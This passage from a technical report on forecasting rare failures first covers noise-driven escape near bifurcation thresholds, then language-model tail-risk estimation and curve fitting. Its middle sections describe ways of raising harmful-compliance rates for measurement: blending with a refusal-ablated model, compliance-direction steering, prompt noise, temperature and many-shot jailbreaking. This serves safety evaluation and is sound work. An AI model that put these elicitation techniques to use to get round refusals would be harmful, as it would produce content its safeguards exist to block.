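For small δ this is (2/3)δ³ + (4/15)δ⁵, so the true barrier rises faster than the near-threshold law. The local scaling exponent, measured against the distance d, is 1.5 at the threshold, 1.62 at d = 0.25 and 2.03 at d = 0.64. With N = 100 and d = 0.64, the near-threshold law gives a lifetime about 430,000 times too short. A forecaster using it would overestimate the danger, which is a serious mistake but safer than underestimating it.

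A forecast from measurements near the threshold underestimates the failure rate if the local exponent falls between those measurements and the target setting, and overestimates it if the exponent rises. The exponent's value at the threshold is not enough to predict which will happen.

### Slowing down near the threshold

As the landscape flattens, a disturbed system takes longer to return to its stable state, an effect called *critical slowing down*. In the Verhulst model the recovery time is 1/d, so a population at B = 1.01 needs about a hundred average lifetimes to recover. For the merger of a stable and an unstable state, *Universal finite-time scaling in the transcritical, saddle-node, and pitchfork discrete and continuous* (2024) gives a recovery time of 1/(2√d).

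The scaling exponent depends on which control parameter the tester uses to measure distance from the threshold. If the tester measures distance by a quantity proportional to √d, the recovery time is inversely proportional to that quantity, and the barrier's scaling exponent is 3 instead of 3/2. A scaling exponent can therefore be interpreted only if we know which parameter was varied.

Slowing down is also why such different systems share the same laws. Near the threshold, one motion becomes much slower than all the others, and that motion alone determines whether the system escapes. It is too slow to respond to rapid fluctuations, so most kinds of Gaussian noise affect it in the same way as the independent kicks in Freidlin and Wentzell's model.

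But a slow system may also fail to keep up with changes in its surroundings. Ryvkine, Dykman and Golding, in *Scaling and crossovers in activated escape near a bifurcation point*, worked out what happens when a periodic force acts on the system. Their control parameter is the force's strength, A, and the threshold is the value of A at which the stable state disappears. They found three regimes.

If the force changes slowly, the ball follows the valley floor. Most escapes happen when the hill is lowest in each cycle, and the barrier grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from the threshold, as it would without a periodic force.

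Closer to the threshold, the valley almost vanishes once per cycle, and the ball then recovers too slowly to follow the valley floor. The valley may disappear briefly and return before the ball has rolled away, so a stable state survives at forces that would destroy it if they were constant. The threshold moves to a higher value of A, and the scaling exponent becomes 2.

Even closer to the threshold, the ball takes longer than a whole cycle to recover, so it responds only to the average force over the cycle. Because that average is constant, the exponent returns to 3/2.

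The exponent changes from 3/2 to 2 when the recovery time reaches roughly the geometric mean of the driving period and the ordinary recovery time, which is earlier than one would expect. If the period is 100 times the ordinary recovery time, the change starts when recovery has slowed tenfold, although recovery still takes only a tenth of a cycle. A tester who checked only that the system recovers much faster than its surroundings change would miss the change in exponent.

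Ryvkine and colleagues tested the theory on a ball in the landscape U = −q³/3 + q/4 − Aq cos(ωt), whose ordinary recovery time is 1. For a very slow force the threshold is at A = 0.25, and for a somewhat faster one it is at about 0.25 + 0.35ω. They calculated the barrier numerically from the easiest escape path, and this is how it grew near the threshold:

| Driving frequency ω | Scaling exponent |
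|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3/2 over a broad range, then 2 in a narrow range near the threshold |
| 0.25 | Almost only 2 near the threshold |
| 0.5 | 2 at some distance, 3/2 very close to the threshold |
| 1 | 3/2 |

They then simulated the noisy motion directly. For each combination of force and frequency, they recorded about 100,000 escapes at each of two to four noise strengths, and estimated the barrier from how the logarithm of the escape rate changed with noise strength. The choice of noise strengths did not affect the result as long as the barrier was at least about six times the noise strength. The simulated barriers agreed very well with the calculated ones at all four frequencies.

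This is strong evidence for the theory in a model where the equations are known. It also shows how a forecaster with perfect data could still go wrong. For slow driving, let η be the distance from the true threshold in its natural unit, the amount by which the driving shifts the threshold. The barrier is close to 0.63η² up to about η = 2. From about η = 3 it is close to (4/3)(η − 1)^(3/2), plus a small correction. Someone who measured only the first range and extended the square law to η = 10 would predict a barrier of 63, while the true value is about 37.

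A steady drift in the control parameter causes a related problem. Experimenters often raise a current or a magnetic field gradually and record when the system escapes. Herbert and Bouchet (2017), in *Predictability of escape for a stochastic saddle-node bifurcation*, studied a model of such a ramp and noted that the usual theory of escape times does not apply, since the landscape keeps changing. The ball crosses the hill early if the noise is strong compared with the speed of the ramp, but if the noise is weak, it leaves only around the time the hill disappears. In that case, experimenters can learn where the threshold is from the escape times, but little about the barrier.

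### Other ways for a barrier to vanish

Two further cases give exponents well below 3/2.

The first occurs in *underdamped* systems, where friction is so weak that a disturbed system swings back and forth many times before it settles. Dykman and colleagues showed that the barrier in such a system can vanish while the valley floor and the hilltop stay where they are, because the whole landscape between them flattens in proportion to d. The height of the hill is then proportional to d, so the scaling exponent is 1. They called this a *nonlocal* bifurcation.

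Their example, an oscillator under a strong periodic force, has both kinds of threshold. It has two stable states for a range of force intensities β. Near the upper end of the range, one state disappears by merging with an unstable one, and the exponent is 3/2. Near the lower end, the other state's barrier is proportional to √β, so the exponent is 1/2 if the tester varies the intensity. Because intensity is the square of the force's amplitude, the exponent is 1 if the tester varies the amplitude instead.

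The linear law also fails very close to the threshold, where the motion becomes so slow that even weak friction dominates it. There the stable and unstable states do approach each other, and the exponent changes to 3/2. A forecaster who took measurements only this close to the threshold would overestimate the barrier farther away.

In the other case, the exponent depends on the noise as well as the type of threshold. *Poisson noise induced switching in driven micromechanical resonators* (2011) compares ordinary Gaussian noise with *Poisson noise*, a series of similar pulses at random times. In the same type of device, the measured exponent was 1.31 ± 0.20 for Gaussian noise and 0.61 ± 0.08 for Poisson noise. Theory predicts 3/2 for Gaussian noise and 1/2, with an additional logarithmic factor, for Poisson noise. In a simple picture, the 1/2 arises because each pulse moves the system by a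 fixed amount, so the number of pulses needed to escape is proportional to the distance between the stable and unstable states, which is 2√d. Neither measurement is very precise, but the two clearly differ.

### What laboratories have measured

The 3/2 law has practical uses. A Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two superconductors, can carry a current without resistance up to a critical value, but noise makes it switch out of this state at a slightly lower current. According to Ryvkine and colleagues, measuring this switching has become a standard way to determine the critical current, and researchers use the same idea to study magnetic reversals in nanomagnets. *Mesoscopic physics of nanomechanical systems* (2022) also notes that the law is widely used to find junction parameters.

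Such applications assume the exponent, so they are weak tests of it. A fitted exponent depends heavily on where the experimenter places the threshold. Suppose the true exponent is 3/2 and an experimenter measures the barrier without error at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 from the true threshold. If the experimenter places the threshold 0.02 too far away, the fitted exponent is 1.72, and if they place it 0.02 too near, it is 1.28.

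Stambaugh and Chan tested this directly in *Noise activated switching in a driven, nonlinear micromechanical oscillator*. Their device was a silicon plate half a millimetre wide that twisted back and forth on two thin rods. Under a strong periodic force, it could vibrate with a large or a small amplitude, and the large vibration became unstable at a certain driving frequency. The experimenters set the plate vibrating strongly, added electrical noise and measured how long it took to drop to the small vibration. They reset it and repeated the measurement many times.

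The waiting times were exponentially distributed. The logarithm of the switching rate varied linearly with the inverse of the noise intensity, and the slope gave the barrier at one driving frequency. Repeating the measurement at other frequencies gave scaling exponents of 1.38 ± 0.15 and 1.40 ± 0.15 for two devices whose damping differed by a factor of four.

Both results agree with 3/2, and the experiment supports the theory well, but a forecaster would need much greater precision. Over a tenfold increase in distance, an uncertainty of 0.15 in this exponent changes the barrier by a factor of 1.4 in either direction. If the best estimate of the exponent in the escape rate is 20 at the target setting, the plausible range is about 14 to 28, and the forecast rates at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of more than a million.

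The exponent also depends on the route to the threshold. Stambaugh and Chan mention an experiment by Aldridge and Cleland on a vibrating nanoscale beam, in which the barrier grew as the square of the distance from the threshold. They explain that Aldridge and Cleland changed the strength and frequency of the force together to keep the two vibrations equally likely. This path leads to a point where both stable states merge with the unstable one. Stambaugh and Chan changed only the frequency, and on their path only one stable state disappeared.

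In a later experiment, reported in *Activation barrier scaling and crossover for noise-induced switching in a micromechanical parametric oscillator*, Chan and Stambaugh measured the barrier far enough from the threshold to see the exponent change. They varied the stiffness of a similar device periodically, at about twice its natural frequency. This produces two stable vibrations that differ only in timing and, at lower driving frequencies, a third stable state in which the plate is at rest. Three states merge at each of the two thresholds, and theory predicts an exponent of 2.

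Close to the thresholds, the measured exponents were 2.0 ± 0.1 for escape from the vibrations and 2.00 ± 0.03 for escape from rest. Further away, they changed to 1.43 ± 0.02 and 1.53 ± 0.02. Chan and Stambaugh attribute the values further away to the damping and other properties of their particular device, even though these values are close to the 3/2 law and have small errors. Similarly driven electrons in a trap gave different values.

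Still further from the threshold, the barrier for escape from rest kept rising, but the barrier for escape from the vibrations stopped growing. Anyone who extended either of the earlier power laws for the vibrations into this range would have wrongly predicted that the vibrating system kept becoming more stable.

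## Choosing what to vary so that the failure becomes common

To forecast a rare failure of a language model, a tester first has to choose a control parameter. The choice matters because it has to make a one-in-a-million failure happen in at least 1% of answers, without turning it into a different kind of failure. Five candidates are available:

| Control parameter | Value in real use | Expected law where failures are rare | Sharp transition reported? |
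|---|---|---|---|
| Share a of an unsafe model in a blend | 0 | Log of the failure rate linear in a | No |
| Sampling temperature T | Often 0.6 to 1 | Log of the failure rate linear in 1/T | Yes, from meaningful text to nonsense, but disputed |
| Steering strength m | 0 | Log-odds of failure linear in m | No, but strong steering garbles the text |
| Number N of bad examples in the prompt | 0 | Log-odds of failure linear in a power of N | A steep but smooth crossover |
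| Training checkpoint | The released model | No general law | Yes, in small models |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). For rare failures they are almost the same as ln p.

### Blending two models

A language model's probabilities for the next token come from scores called *logits*. If two models use the same set of tokens, a tester can average their logits at every step and sample from the result:

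blended logits = (1 − a) × safe model's logits + a × unsafe model's logits.

In May 2026, Francisco Pernice of MIT and Santiago Aranguri of the company Goodfire turned this into a forecasting method they call *Logit Path Extrapolation*. Their safe model was Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The unsafe one was the same model after someone had removed the direction in its internal activations that leads it to refuse. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each answer complied.

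For each request, the method starts near the safe model, at a = 0.05, and raises a in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half comply. It then works back towards the safe model with a larger sample at each step, up to 100 answers, until a sample contains no compliant answer. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using only rates below 50%, and extends the line to a = 0.

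To find the true rates, Pernice and Aranguri sampled 100,000 answers to each request from the safe model. They then selected the requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, and divided them into those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 and those with none. They tested whether each method could tell the two groups apart. Logit Path Extrapolation matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat importance sampling, which samples from the unsafe model and corrects for the difference. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

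The thirtyfold reduction is impressive, but it concerns how well the forecasts rank requests. It is based on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher forecast than one from the second. If every forecast were a thousand times too high, the AUROC would be the same. Pernice and Aranguri also plotted forecasts next to measured rates for individual requests, but a company can't use the thirtyfold figure to estimate how many harmful answers to expect per day.

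The test also provides little information about rates far below one in 100,000. Even at that rate, the grouping depends partly on chance, because a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no compliant answer in 100,000 attempts.

Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere. With 100 answers per step, the fit can only include rates of about 1% or higher, so forecasting a rate of one in 100,000 requires extending the line over three orders of magnitude.

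### Why the line may be straight or bent

The shape of the line is easiest to derive if the blend reweights whole answers instead of single tokens. Let P(y) and U(y) be the probabilities that the safe and unsafe models give to an answer y, and let L(y) = ln(U(y)/P(y)). The blend is then

P_a(y) = P(y) exp(a L(y)) / Z(a),

where Z(a) is the sum of P(y) exp(a L(y)) over all answers. This is the safe model at a = 0 and the unsafe model at a = 1. Dorman and colleagues use the same kind of reweighting to study rare answers, but with a property of the text, such as how hard it is to read, in place of L.

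Let Z_F(a) be the same sum over failing answers only. The failure rate is Z_F(a)/Z(a), so its logarithm is ln Z_F(a) − ln Z(a). The first derivative of ln Z(a) is the mean of L over the blend's answers, and the second is the variance. The derivatives of ln Z_F(a) are the mean and variance among failures. Therefore

slope of ln P(failure) = mean of L among failures − mean of L among all answers,

curvature of ln P(failure) = variance of L among failures − variance of L among all answers.

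The line is straight where L varies as much among failures as it does overall. It must flatten once most answers are failures, because the mean of L among failures is then close to its overall mean. The fit therefore leaves out high compliance rates. Using log-odds removes the problem, because their slope and curvature depend on how failures differ from harmless answers rather than from all answers.

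An invented example shows how much the curvature matters. Suppose the safe model fails once in a million answers and the unsafe one in 90% of them. L follows a normal distribution in each group, with a variance of 16 among harmless answers. A tester finds the exact blends that fail in 10% and 1% of answers, and draws a straight line through the logarithms of these rates:

| Variance of L among failures | Forecast failures per million answers | True value |
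|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.22 | 1 |

These are good forecasts for a line extended four orders of magnitude beyond the data. But the last one understates the risk almost fivefold, which is worrying. A variance of 24 instead of 16 means a standard deviation of 4.9 instead of 4, a difference a tester could easily overlook.

How a failure comes about determines which way the line bends. If a failure depends on a single choice between two tokens, the log-odds are exactly linear in a. Refusals may be close to this case. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Compliance with harmful requests may therefore be an unusually favourable test for Logit Path Extrapolation.

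If a failure needs many choices in a row, a straight line tends to overestimate the risk. In the extreme example of the 1,000 coin tosses, the straight line was more than a thousand times too high. Nearly all runs with at least 60% heads have only slightly more than 600 heads, so L hardly varies among the "failures", although it varies a lot overall.

The opposite happens if a failure can arise in several ways and the blend promotes some more than others. L then varies more among failures, and the line underestimates the risk. The underestimate is worst if the blend does not promote one of the ways at all. Averaging over prompts has the same effect. Even if each prompt's line is straight, the slopes differ, so the average rate falls more slowly at small a than at large a.

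Real blends work token by token, which only approximates this calculation. At each step where the models disagree, the blended probabilities add up to less than 1, so the software has to divide them by their sum to make them add up to 1. This gives extra weight to answers that pass through points of disagreement.

For example, suppose the safe model starts to comply 1% of the time and the unsafe model 99% of the time. An equal blend of the two starts to comply 50% of the time. Suppose also that the models continue refusals identically, but that after a compliant start they give usable details 10% and 90% of the time. The blended probabilities at that step add up to 0.6 before rescaling. If the blend reweighted whole answers, the probability of a compliant start would be 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%.

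Research on sampling temperature has found the same gap. In a two-token example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that start with the less likely token have a total probability of 0.308 when the temperature change is applied one token at a time, and 0.213 when the same change is applied to whole answers. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the rescaling factor is the same after every possible beginning. The factor varies in real models, as *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) found for a related sampling method in Pythia-2.8B. According to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), closing the gap takes a lot of computation because the right probability for the next token depends on everything that could follow it.

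The two kinds of blend are identical at a = 0 and a = 1, so blending by token changes the shape of the curve but not the rate to be forecast. Blending by token also has its own exact formula for the slope. For each token in an answer, the tester takes the log ratio of the two models' probabilities and subtracts the average log ratio over all the tokens the blend could have chosen at that point. The sum of these differences over the answer is M, and the slope of ln P(failure) is the mean of M among failures. The tester already needs both models' probabilities to make the blend, so checking the fitted slope this way requires no extra answers.

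### Temperature

Temperature is the easiest parameter to change, since the software only has to divide all logits by T. Raising it above 1 is the same as blending the model with one that picks every token with equal probability, where the second model's share is a = 1 − 1/T. The logarithm of the failure rate should therefore be roughly linear in 1/T, by the derivation above. Chemists call this relationship the *Arrhenius law*. In its simplest form, the rate at temperature T is the rate at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T.

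But the "unsafe model" in this blend produces random tokens, so a higher temperature makes nonsense more likely as well as harm. The effect on rare failures is also small. Under the simple law, a temperature of 1.2 turns a one-in-a-million failure into a one-in-100,000 failure, and even a temperature of 2 raises it only to one in a thousand.

Text may become meaningless before the temperature is high enough to make the failure common. In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, Sun and Haghighat (2025) had Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters continue Wikipedia text at different temperatures. They found a sharp transition to nonsense at a temperature of about 1.2. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) reports a transition at a lower temperature, about 0.8.

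Researchers dispute whether these are real phase transitions. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, built an artificial language whose exact probabilities they could calculate. They varied the temperature and saw only smooth changes in the correlations between distant tokens. This doesn't settle the question for trained models, but nonsense outputs are useless for forecasting whether or not the transitions are real.

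Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested the Arrhenius law on failure rates directly. The experiment added random noise to harmful prompts so that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct complied with a few percent of them, and then repeated the measurement at five temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. The simple law overstated the effect of temperature in both directions. A law with two parts worked much better:

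p = exp(−A − B/T).

Here A and B depend on the prompt, and only B/T changes with temperature. Using data from T = 1 alone, this law predicted the rates at the other four temperatures with 3.7 to 7.5 times less error.

The constant part, A, averages 1.8 for this model. A tester who measured the rate at T = 1.5 and used the simple law to forecast the rate at T = 1 would therefore get a result that was too low by a factor of exp(A/2), or about 2.5. The rates also depend heavily on the grader. When Biroli checked a sample by hand, only 14% of the answers that the main automated grader had flagged were harmful.

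Raising the temperature doesn't always raise the failure rate. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models at temperatures from 0 to 1, and found the lowest compliance, 3.0%, at a temperature of 1. Larsen suspects that some of the answers were too incoherent to count as compliant. Howard and colleagues looked only at prompts that a model refuses when it always picks the most likely token. At a temperature of 2, seven models still refused 84% to 98% of the time, but for 14.5% to 38% of these prompts, at least one answer in ten was coherent and not a refusal.

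The results are compatible because randomness occasionally makes a model answer a prompt it normally refuses, or refuse one it normally answers. The average failure rate over all prompts can therefore stay the same or fall while the rare failures become more common. Anyone who varies temperature should track each prompt separately.

### Steering and examples in the prompt

*Activation steering* adds a vector to a model's activations while it writes. A tester can find a suitable vector by comparing average activations on examples with and without the behaviour. The steering strength m is the size of the added vector.

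Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose one law for steering and for examples in the prompt:

log-odds of the behaviour = b + km + gN^s.

N is the number of examples, and b, k, g and s are fitted constants, with s below 1 because each new example adds less than the one before. The steering term rests on the assumption that models represent a behaviour as a direction in their activations, so each unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds.

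They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with yes-or-no questions such as whether the model would say something typical of a psychopath. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, even for steering strengths left out of the fit. This is good evidence for the middle of the curve, but it hardly tests the tail, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a forecast of one in a thousand looks almost perfect even if the true rate is one in a million.

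Biroli's experiments allow a small test at lower rates. They pushed activations along a direction that predicts compliance, and along a random direction for comparison. The share of answers that the grader flagged was:

| Size of the push | −60 | −30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction that predicts compliance | 1.1% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Random direction | 8.9% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.2% |

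A straight line through the log-odds of the two highest rates in the first row predicts a rate of 8.1% without a push and 2.2% at −60. The second prediction is twice the measured rate, even though the extrapolation covers little more than one order of magnitude.

It is also unclear whether steering causes failures in the usual way. Biroli compared noisy versions of the same prompt and found that a natural difference in activations along this direction went with about 30 times as much change in the log failure rate as an artificial push of the same size. The natural differences evidently involve more than this one direction.

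Steering is useful only at strengths where harmful answers are becoming more common and still make sense. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), weak steering of Qwen3.5-27B produced one misaligned answer in 313, while strong steering made the answers incoherent. The paper states that this doesn't establish a phase transition. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar loss of coherence when the same steering is applied at every token.

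Examples in the prompt keep the text coherent, and enough of them can make even a well-trained model misbehave. The change can look sudden when plotted against the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues predict where it happens by finding the point at which the log-odds of misbehaving reach zero, and their predictions correlated at 0.97 with the measured crossover points. Steering shifts the crossover. For example, if the log-odds grow with the square root of the number of examples (s = 0.5), steering that halves the remaining gap in log-odds cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter.

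The difficulty is that the target setting has no examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that −ln p, where p is the probability of the harmful answer, falls as a power of the number of examples in the prompt. Suppose −ln p is 4 with four examples and 2 with sixteen. The power law then gives 8 for one example and infinity for none, which implies that the failure has zero probability in the target setting.

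The log-odds law gives a finite answer, but it depends on s. For the same two measurements, the law predicts a failure rate without examples of 0.22% if s is 0.5, and 0.03% if s is 0.3. Examples also change the prompt, so the tester measures how readily the model copies a pattern, which may have little to do with how it fails without examples.

### Training checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Early checkpoints are attractive for forecasting because they often have high failure rates, and the failures come from the developer's own model in an ordinary setting. But there is no general law for how the failure rate falls from one checkpoint to the next.

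Biroli compared two points on this path, the base model Qwen2.5-7B and the version trained to follow instructions. With the same noise added to the prompts, the typical compliance rate was about 49% for the base model and 1.2% for the instruction-trained version. The standard deviation of −ln p across prompts rose from 0.32 to 1.76, so training protected the model against some requests far more than others. A forecaster who followed only the typical prompt would miss the requests against which the model was weakly protected.

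Training can also change a model abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports such changes in small models. If one occurs between the measured checkpoints and the released model, the earlier trend may no longer apply. An early checkpoint is more useful as the unsafe model in a blend, because a tester can freely choose the blend's intermediate settings.

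### How far escape theory applies

The mathematics of these methods resembles escape theory, which describes how random noise pushes a system over a barrier. However, no published study appears to have fitted the Freidlin–Wentzell laws, or their WKB counterpart for populations, to the failure rates of AI systems. Some research applies escape theory to training. *Embedding generalization within the learning dynamics* (2024) uses Freidlin–Wentzell theory, and *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) uses Kramers' law. In both papers, the rare event is a change in what a model learns rather than an answer from a finished model.

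Biroli's two-part law is the closest match. It treats an unsafe answer as an escape from a safe region, and some evidence supports this. Among noisy versions of the same prompt, the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, explained 69% of the variation in the log of the failure rate. But Biroli assumed the form of the barrier and fitted its size to observed failures. In the systems that Yan describes, a researcher can calculate the barrier from the equations of motion before observing any escapes.

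Temperature looks like the natural counterpart of noise strength. For one prompt and a limited answer length, the probability of failure behaves like exp(−G/T) as the temperature T approaches zero. Each token in an answer has a gap, which is the difference between its logit and the highest logit at that point, and G is the smallest sum of these gaps over any failing answer.

This limit is of little use at the temperatures people choose. A harmful answer can take an enormous number of forms, and at T = 1 that number can matter as much as the probability of the most likely form. No theorem guarantees an exponential law at these temperatures.

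The barriers may also be too low for escape theory to apply. When a barrier is not high compared with the noise, the escape time depends on where the particle started, so no single rate exists (*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, 2026). The average barriers that Biroli fitted to four safety-trained models, measured as −ln p, were only 2.8 to 4.4. A language model also doesn't settle back after a near miss within an answer, because every token it has written affects the next, so only a new answer is a fresh attempt.

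Noise added to the prompt is another possible counterpart. When Biroli doubled its strength from 0.024 to 0.048, the median failure rate rose from 0.1% to 4.5%. Stronger noise did not raise the rate further, because it destroyed too much of the prompt. Even if an escape law described the failure rate at lower noise strengths, it would predict no failures without noise, but real models can also fail on clean prompts because the software still samples tokens at random.

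The scaling exponents of 3/2 and 2 do not apply here either, because they require a threshold. In a blend of two models with a limited answer length, the failure rate is a smooth function of a, so it has no threshold. The crossover can still be very steep. If L is on average 100 higher among failures than among harmless answers, each step of 0.05 in a multiplies the odds of failure by about 150. A tester using those steps might see failures go from common to absent in a single step and have too few points to fit a line.

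## Measuring moderate rates and fitting the curve

A tester who has chosen a control parameter must still decide where to measure, how many answers to sample at each setting, and which curve to extend to the target. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model becomes safer as the control parameter x rises, and that the target setting is x = 1. The tester samples 1,000 answers at each of four settings:

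| Setting x | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 answers | 300 | 100 | 30 | 10 |

The failure rate falls about threefold with each step of 0.1. If this continues for five more steps, the rate will be about 3 in 100,000 at the target.

### Choosing settings and dividing the budget

A small pilot run, with perhaps 50 answers per setting, shows roughly where failures go from common to scarce, and the useful settings lie in that range. Where nearly every answer fails, the rate hardly changes with x, so measuring it adds little information about the curve. Settings with very rare failures produce too few of them to estimate the rate precisely. An estimate based on ten failures has a relative standard error of about 32%.

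The best evidence on how to divide the budget comes from quantum computing, where engineers forecast how often an error-correcting code will fail. In *Fail fast*, Beverland, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of dividing a fixed number of trials among seven settings, using a code small enough for them to measure its true failure rates to within 1%. Spreading the settings further apart helped moderately. So did giving more trials to settings where failures were rarer, to get about the same number of failures from each, as long as the setting with the lowest failure rate still produced enough. With both changes, 10,000 trials gave almost as accurate a curve as 100,000 trials divided evenly among adjacent settings.

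In the four-point example, equal numbers of failures would mean about 90 answers at x = 0.2 and 2,700 at x = 0.5. If the true curve is a straight line, this makes the forecast slightly less precise, with a 95% interval that extends a factor of 2.8 in each direction, compared with 2.6 when the answers are divided evenly. But it protects against fitting a wrong curve. When the answers are divided evenly, the 300 failures at x = 0.2 dominate the fit, so a curve that is wrong where failures are rare can still look acceptable.

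The calculations below assume that the answers are independent, which is true if each one comes from a fresh prompt. If the tester instead uses 50 prompts 20 times each, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is 1.7 times as large. A tester who reuses prompts can estimate the standard error by resampling whole prompts rather than single answers.

### Fitting a line and carrying the error to the target

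The logarithm of a measured rate p has a standard error of about √((1 − p)/(np)), where n is the number of answers. In the example this is 0.05 at x = 0.2 and 0.31 at x = 0.5, so the fit should give more weight to the more precise points. Weighted regression sets each point's weight w to the inverse square of its standard error, here 429, 111, 31 and 10. In structural engineering, *Enhanced Monte Carlo using Two Scaling or Design Factors* weights points the same way and extends the method to two control parameters.

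The weighted line is ln p = 1.06 − 11.31x, which gives 3.5 failures in 100,000 at x = 1. The variance of the forecast's logarithm is

1/Σw + (1 − x̄)²/Σw(x − x̄)² = 0.002 + 0.230,

where x̄ = 0.235 is the weighted mean of the settings. Nearly all of the error comes from the second term, the uncertainty in the slope multiplied by the distance to the target. The standard error is 0.48, so the 95% interval runs from the forecast divided by exp(1.96 × 0.48) ≈ 2.6 to the forecast multiplied by it, or from 1.4 to 9.1 in 100,000. An unweighted line gives nearly the same forecast, 3.3 in 100,000, but its interval extends a factor of 4.1 in each direction. Ignoring the weights wastes more than half of the data.

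The alternative is to fit by *binomial likelihood*. The tester chooses the curve p(x) that makes the observed counts most probable, by maximising

Σ [k ln p(x) + (n − k) ln(1 − p(x))],

where k is the number of failures at each setting. In the example this gives practically the same forecast and interval. It is the better method when counts are small, because it can use a setting with no failures, whereas zero has no logarithm. Leaving such settings out biases the forecast upwards. If a setting produces one failure on average, 37% of tests there find none, and the remaining tests find 1.58 on average.

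The interval from 1.4 to 9.1 covers only sampling error. It is based on a straight-line fit to the logarithm of the rate, which cannot be right everywhere because it gives rates above 100% when x is below 0.09. A straight line in the log-odds avoids that problem and fits the four points about as well, but its forecast is 1.3 in 100,000, which is below the first line's interval.

### Several curves fit the same points

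To see how much the shape matters, let the curve bend:

p = q exp(−a x^c).

With c = 1 this is the straight line in the log rate. A smaller c makes the curve flatten as x grows, and a larger c makes it steepen. For three values of c, the best fits are:

| c | Expected failures at the four settings | Forecast per 100,000 at x = 1 | 95% interval for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 304, 90, 32, 13 | 38 | 19 to 75 |
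| 1 | 301, 97, 31, 10 | 3.5 | 1.4 to 9.1 |
| 1.5 | 297, 106, 31, 8 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.40 |

The tester observed 300, 100, 30 and 10, and a standard goodness-of-fit test rejects none of these curves. Yet their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 300, and their intervals do not overlap. If c is free to take any positive value, the 95% interval runs from about 2 in 100 million to 9 in 10,000, a factor of almost 40,000, compared with 6.6 for the straight line.

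The range is so wide because extrapolation magnifies small bends. If a parabola meets a straight line at x = 0.2 and x = 0.5, the gap between them is about 18 times as large at x = 1 as in the middle of the measured range. If the gap in the middle changes the rate by 10%, which is about the size of the sampling error at x = 0.3, the forecast at x = 1 changes by a factor of about six.

Sampling more answers reduces uncertainty about the forecast only if the true curve belongs to the family the tester is fitting. Otherwise, the sampling interval shrinks around the wrong value. In a long extrapolation, uncertainty about the curve's shape therefore usually exceeds sampling error, and a narrow interval from a single formula can be misleading.

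A more flexible formula doesn't help either. A parabola fitted to the log rate gives a 95% range from about 1.5 in 100 million to 1.4%. The upper end is higher than the rate measured at x = 0.5, because a parabola can turn upwards. If the tester has good reason to believe the failure only gets rarer as x rises, the formula should rule out curves that turn upwards.

A company that needs a single number could average the three forecasts in the table, weighting each by how well its curve fits. The average is 8.7 in 100,000, two and a half times the straight-line forecast, and about four fifths of it comes from the curve with c = 0.5. The best-fitting curve can therefore understate the expected number of failures, even if it is the most likely of the three.

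### Structures with reduced safety margins

Structural engineers have faced this problem for years, because they need failure probabilities for bridges and offshore platforms that hardly ever fail. They simulate a structure with random loads and material strengths, and calculate its safety margin M, which is negative if it fails. In a method called *enhanced Monte Carlo*, they reduce the margin to make failure common:

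M(λ) = M − (1 − λ) × (mean of M).

At λ = 0 the average margin is zero and failures are common, while λ = 1 is the real structure. The engineers then fit

P(λ) ≈ q exp(−a(λ − b)^c)

and extend the curve to λ = 1. The bent curve in the worked example is this formula with b = 0. Naess, Leira and Batsevych, in *Reliability Analysis of Large Structural Systems*, applied the method to a structure with several thousand possible points of failure.

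Fitting a curve can take far fewer simulations than counting failures directly. *Reliability Assessment of a Bridge Structure Subjected to Chloride Attack* (Leira, Thöns and Faber, 2018) used a simplified model of a Norwegian bridge with 90 parts to estimate the chance that within 60 years enough sea salt would reach the steel somewhere to start corrosion. The estimate from 32,000 simulations was 5.7 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 6.6. Direct counting would have needed about ten times as many simulations. However, this is a short extrapolation, and the interval assumes that the formula is right.

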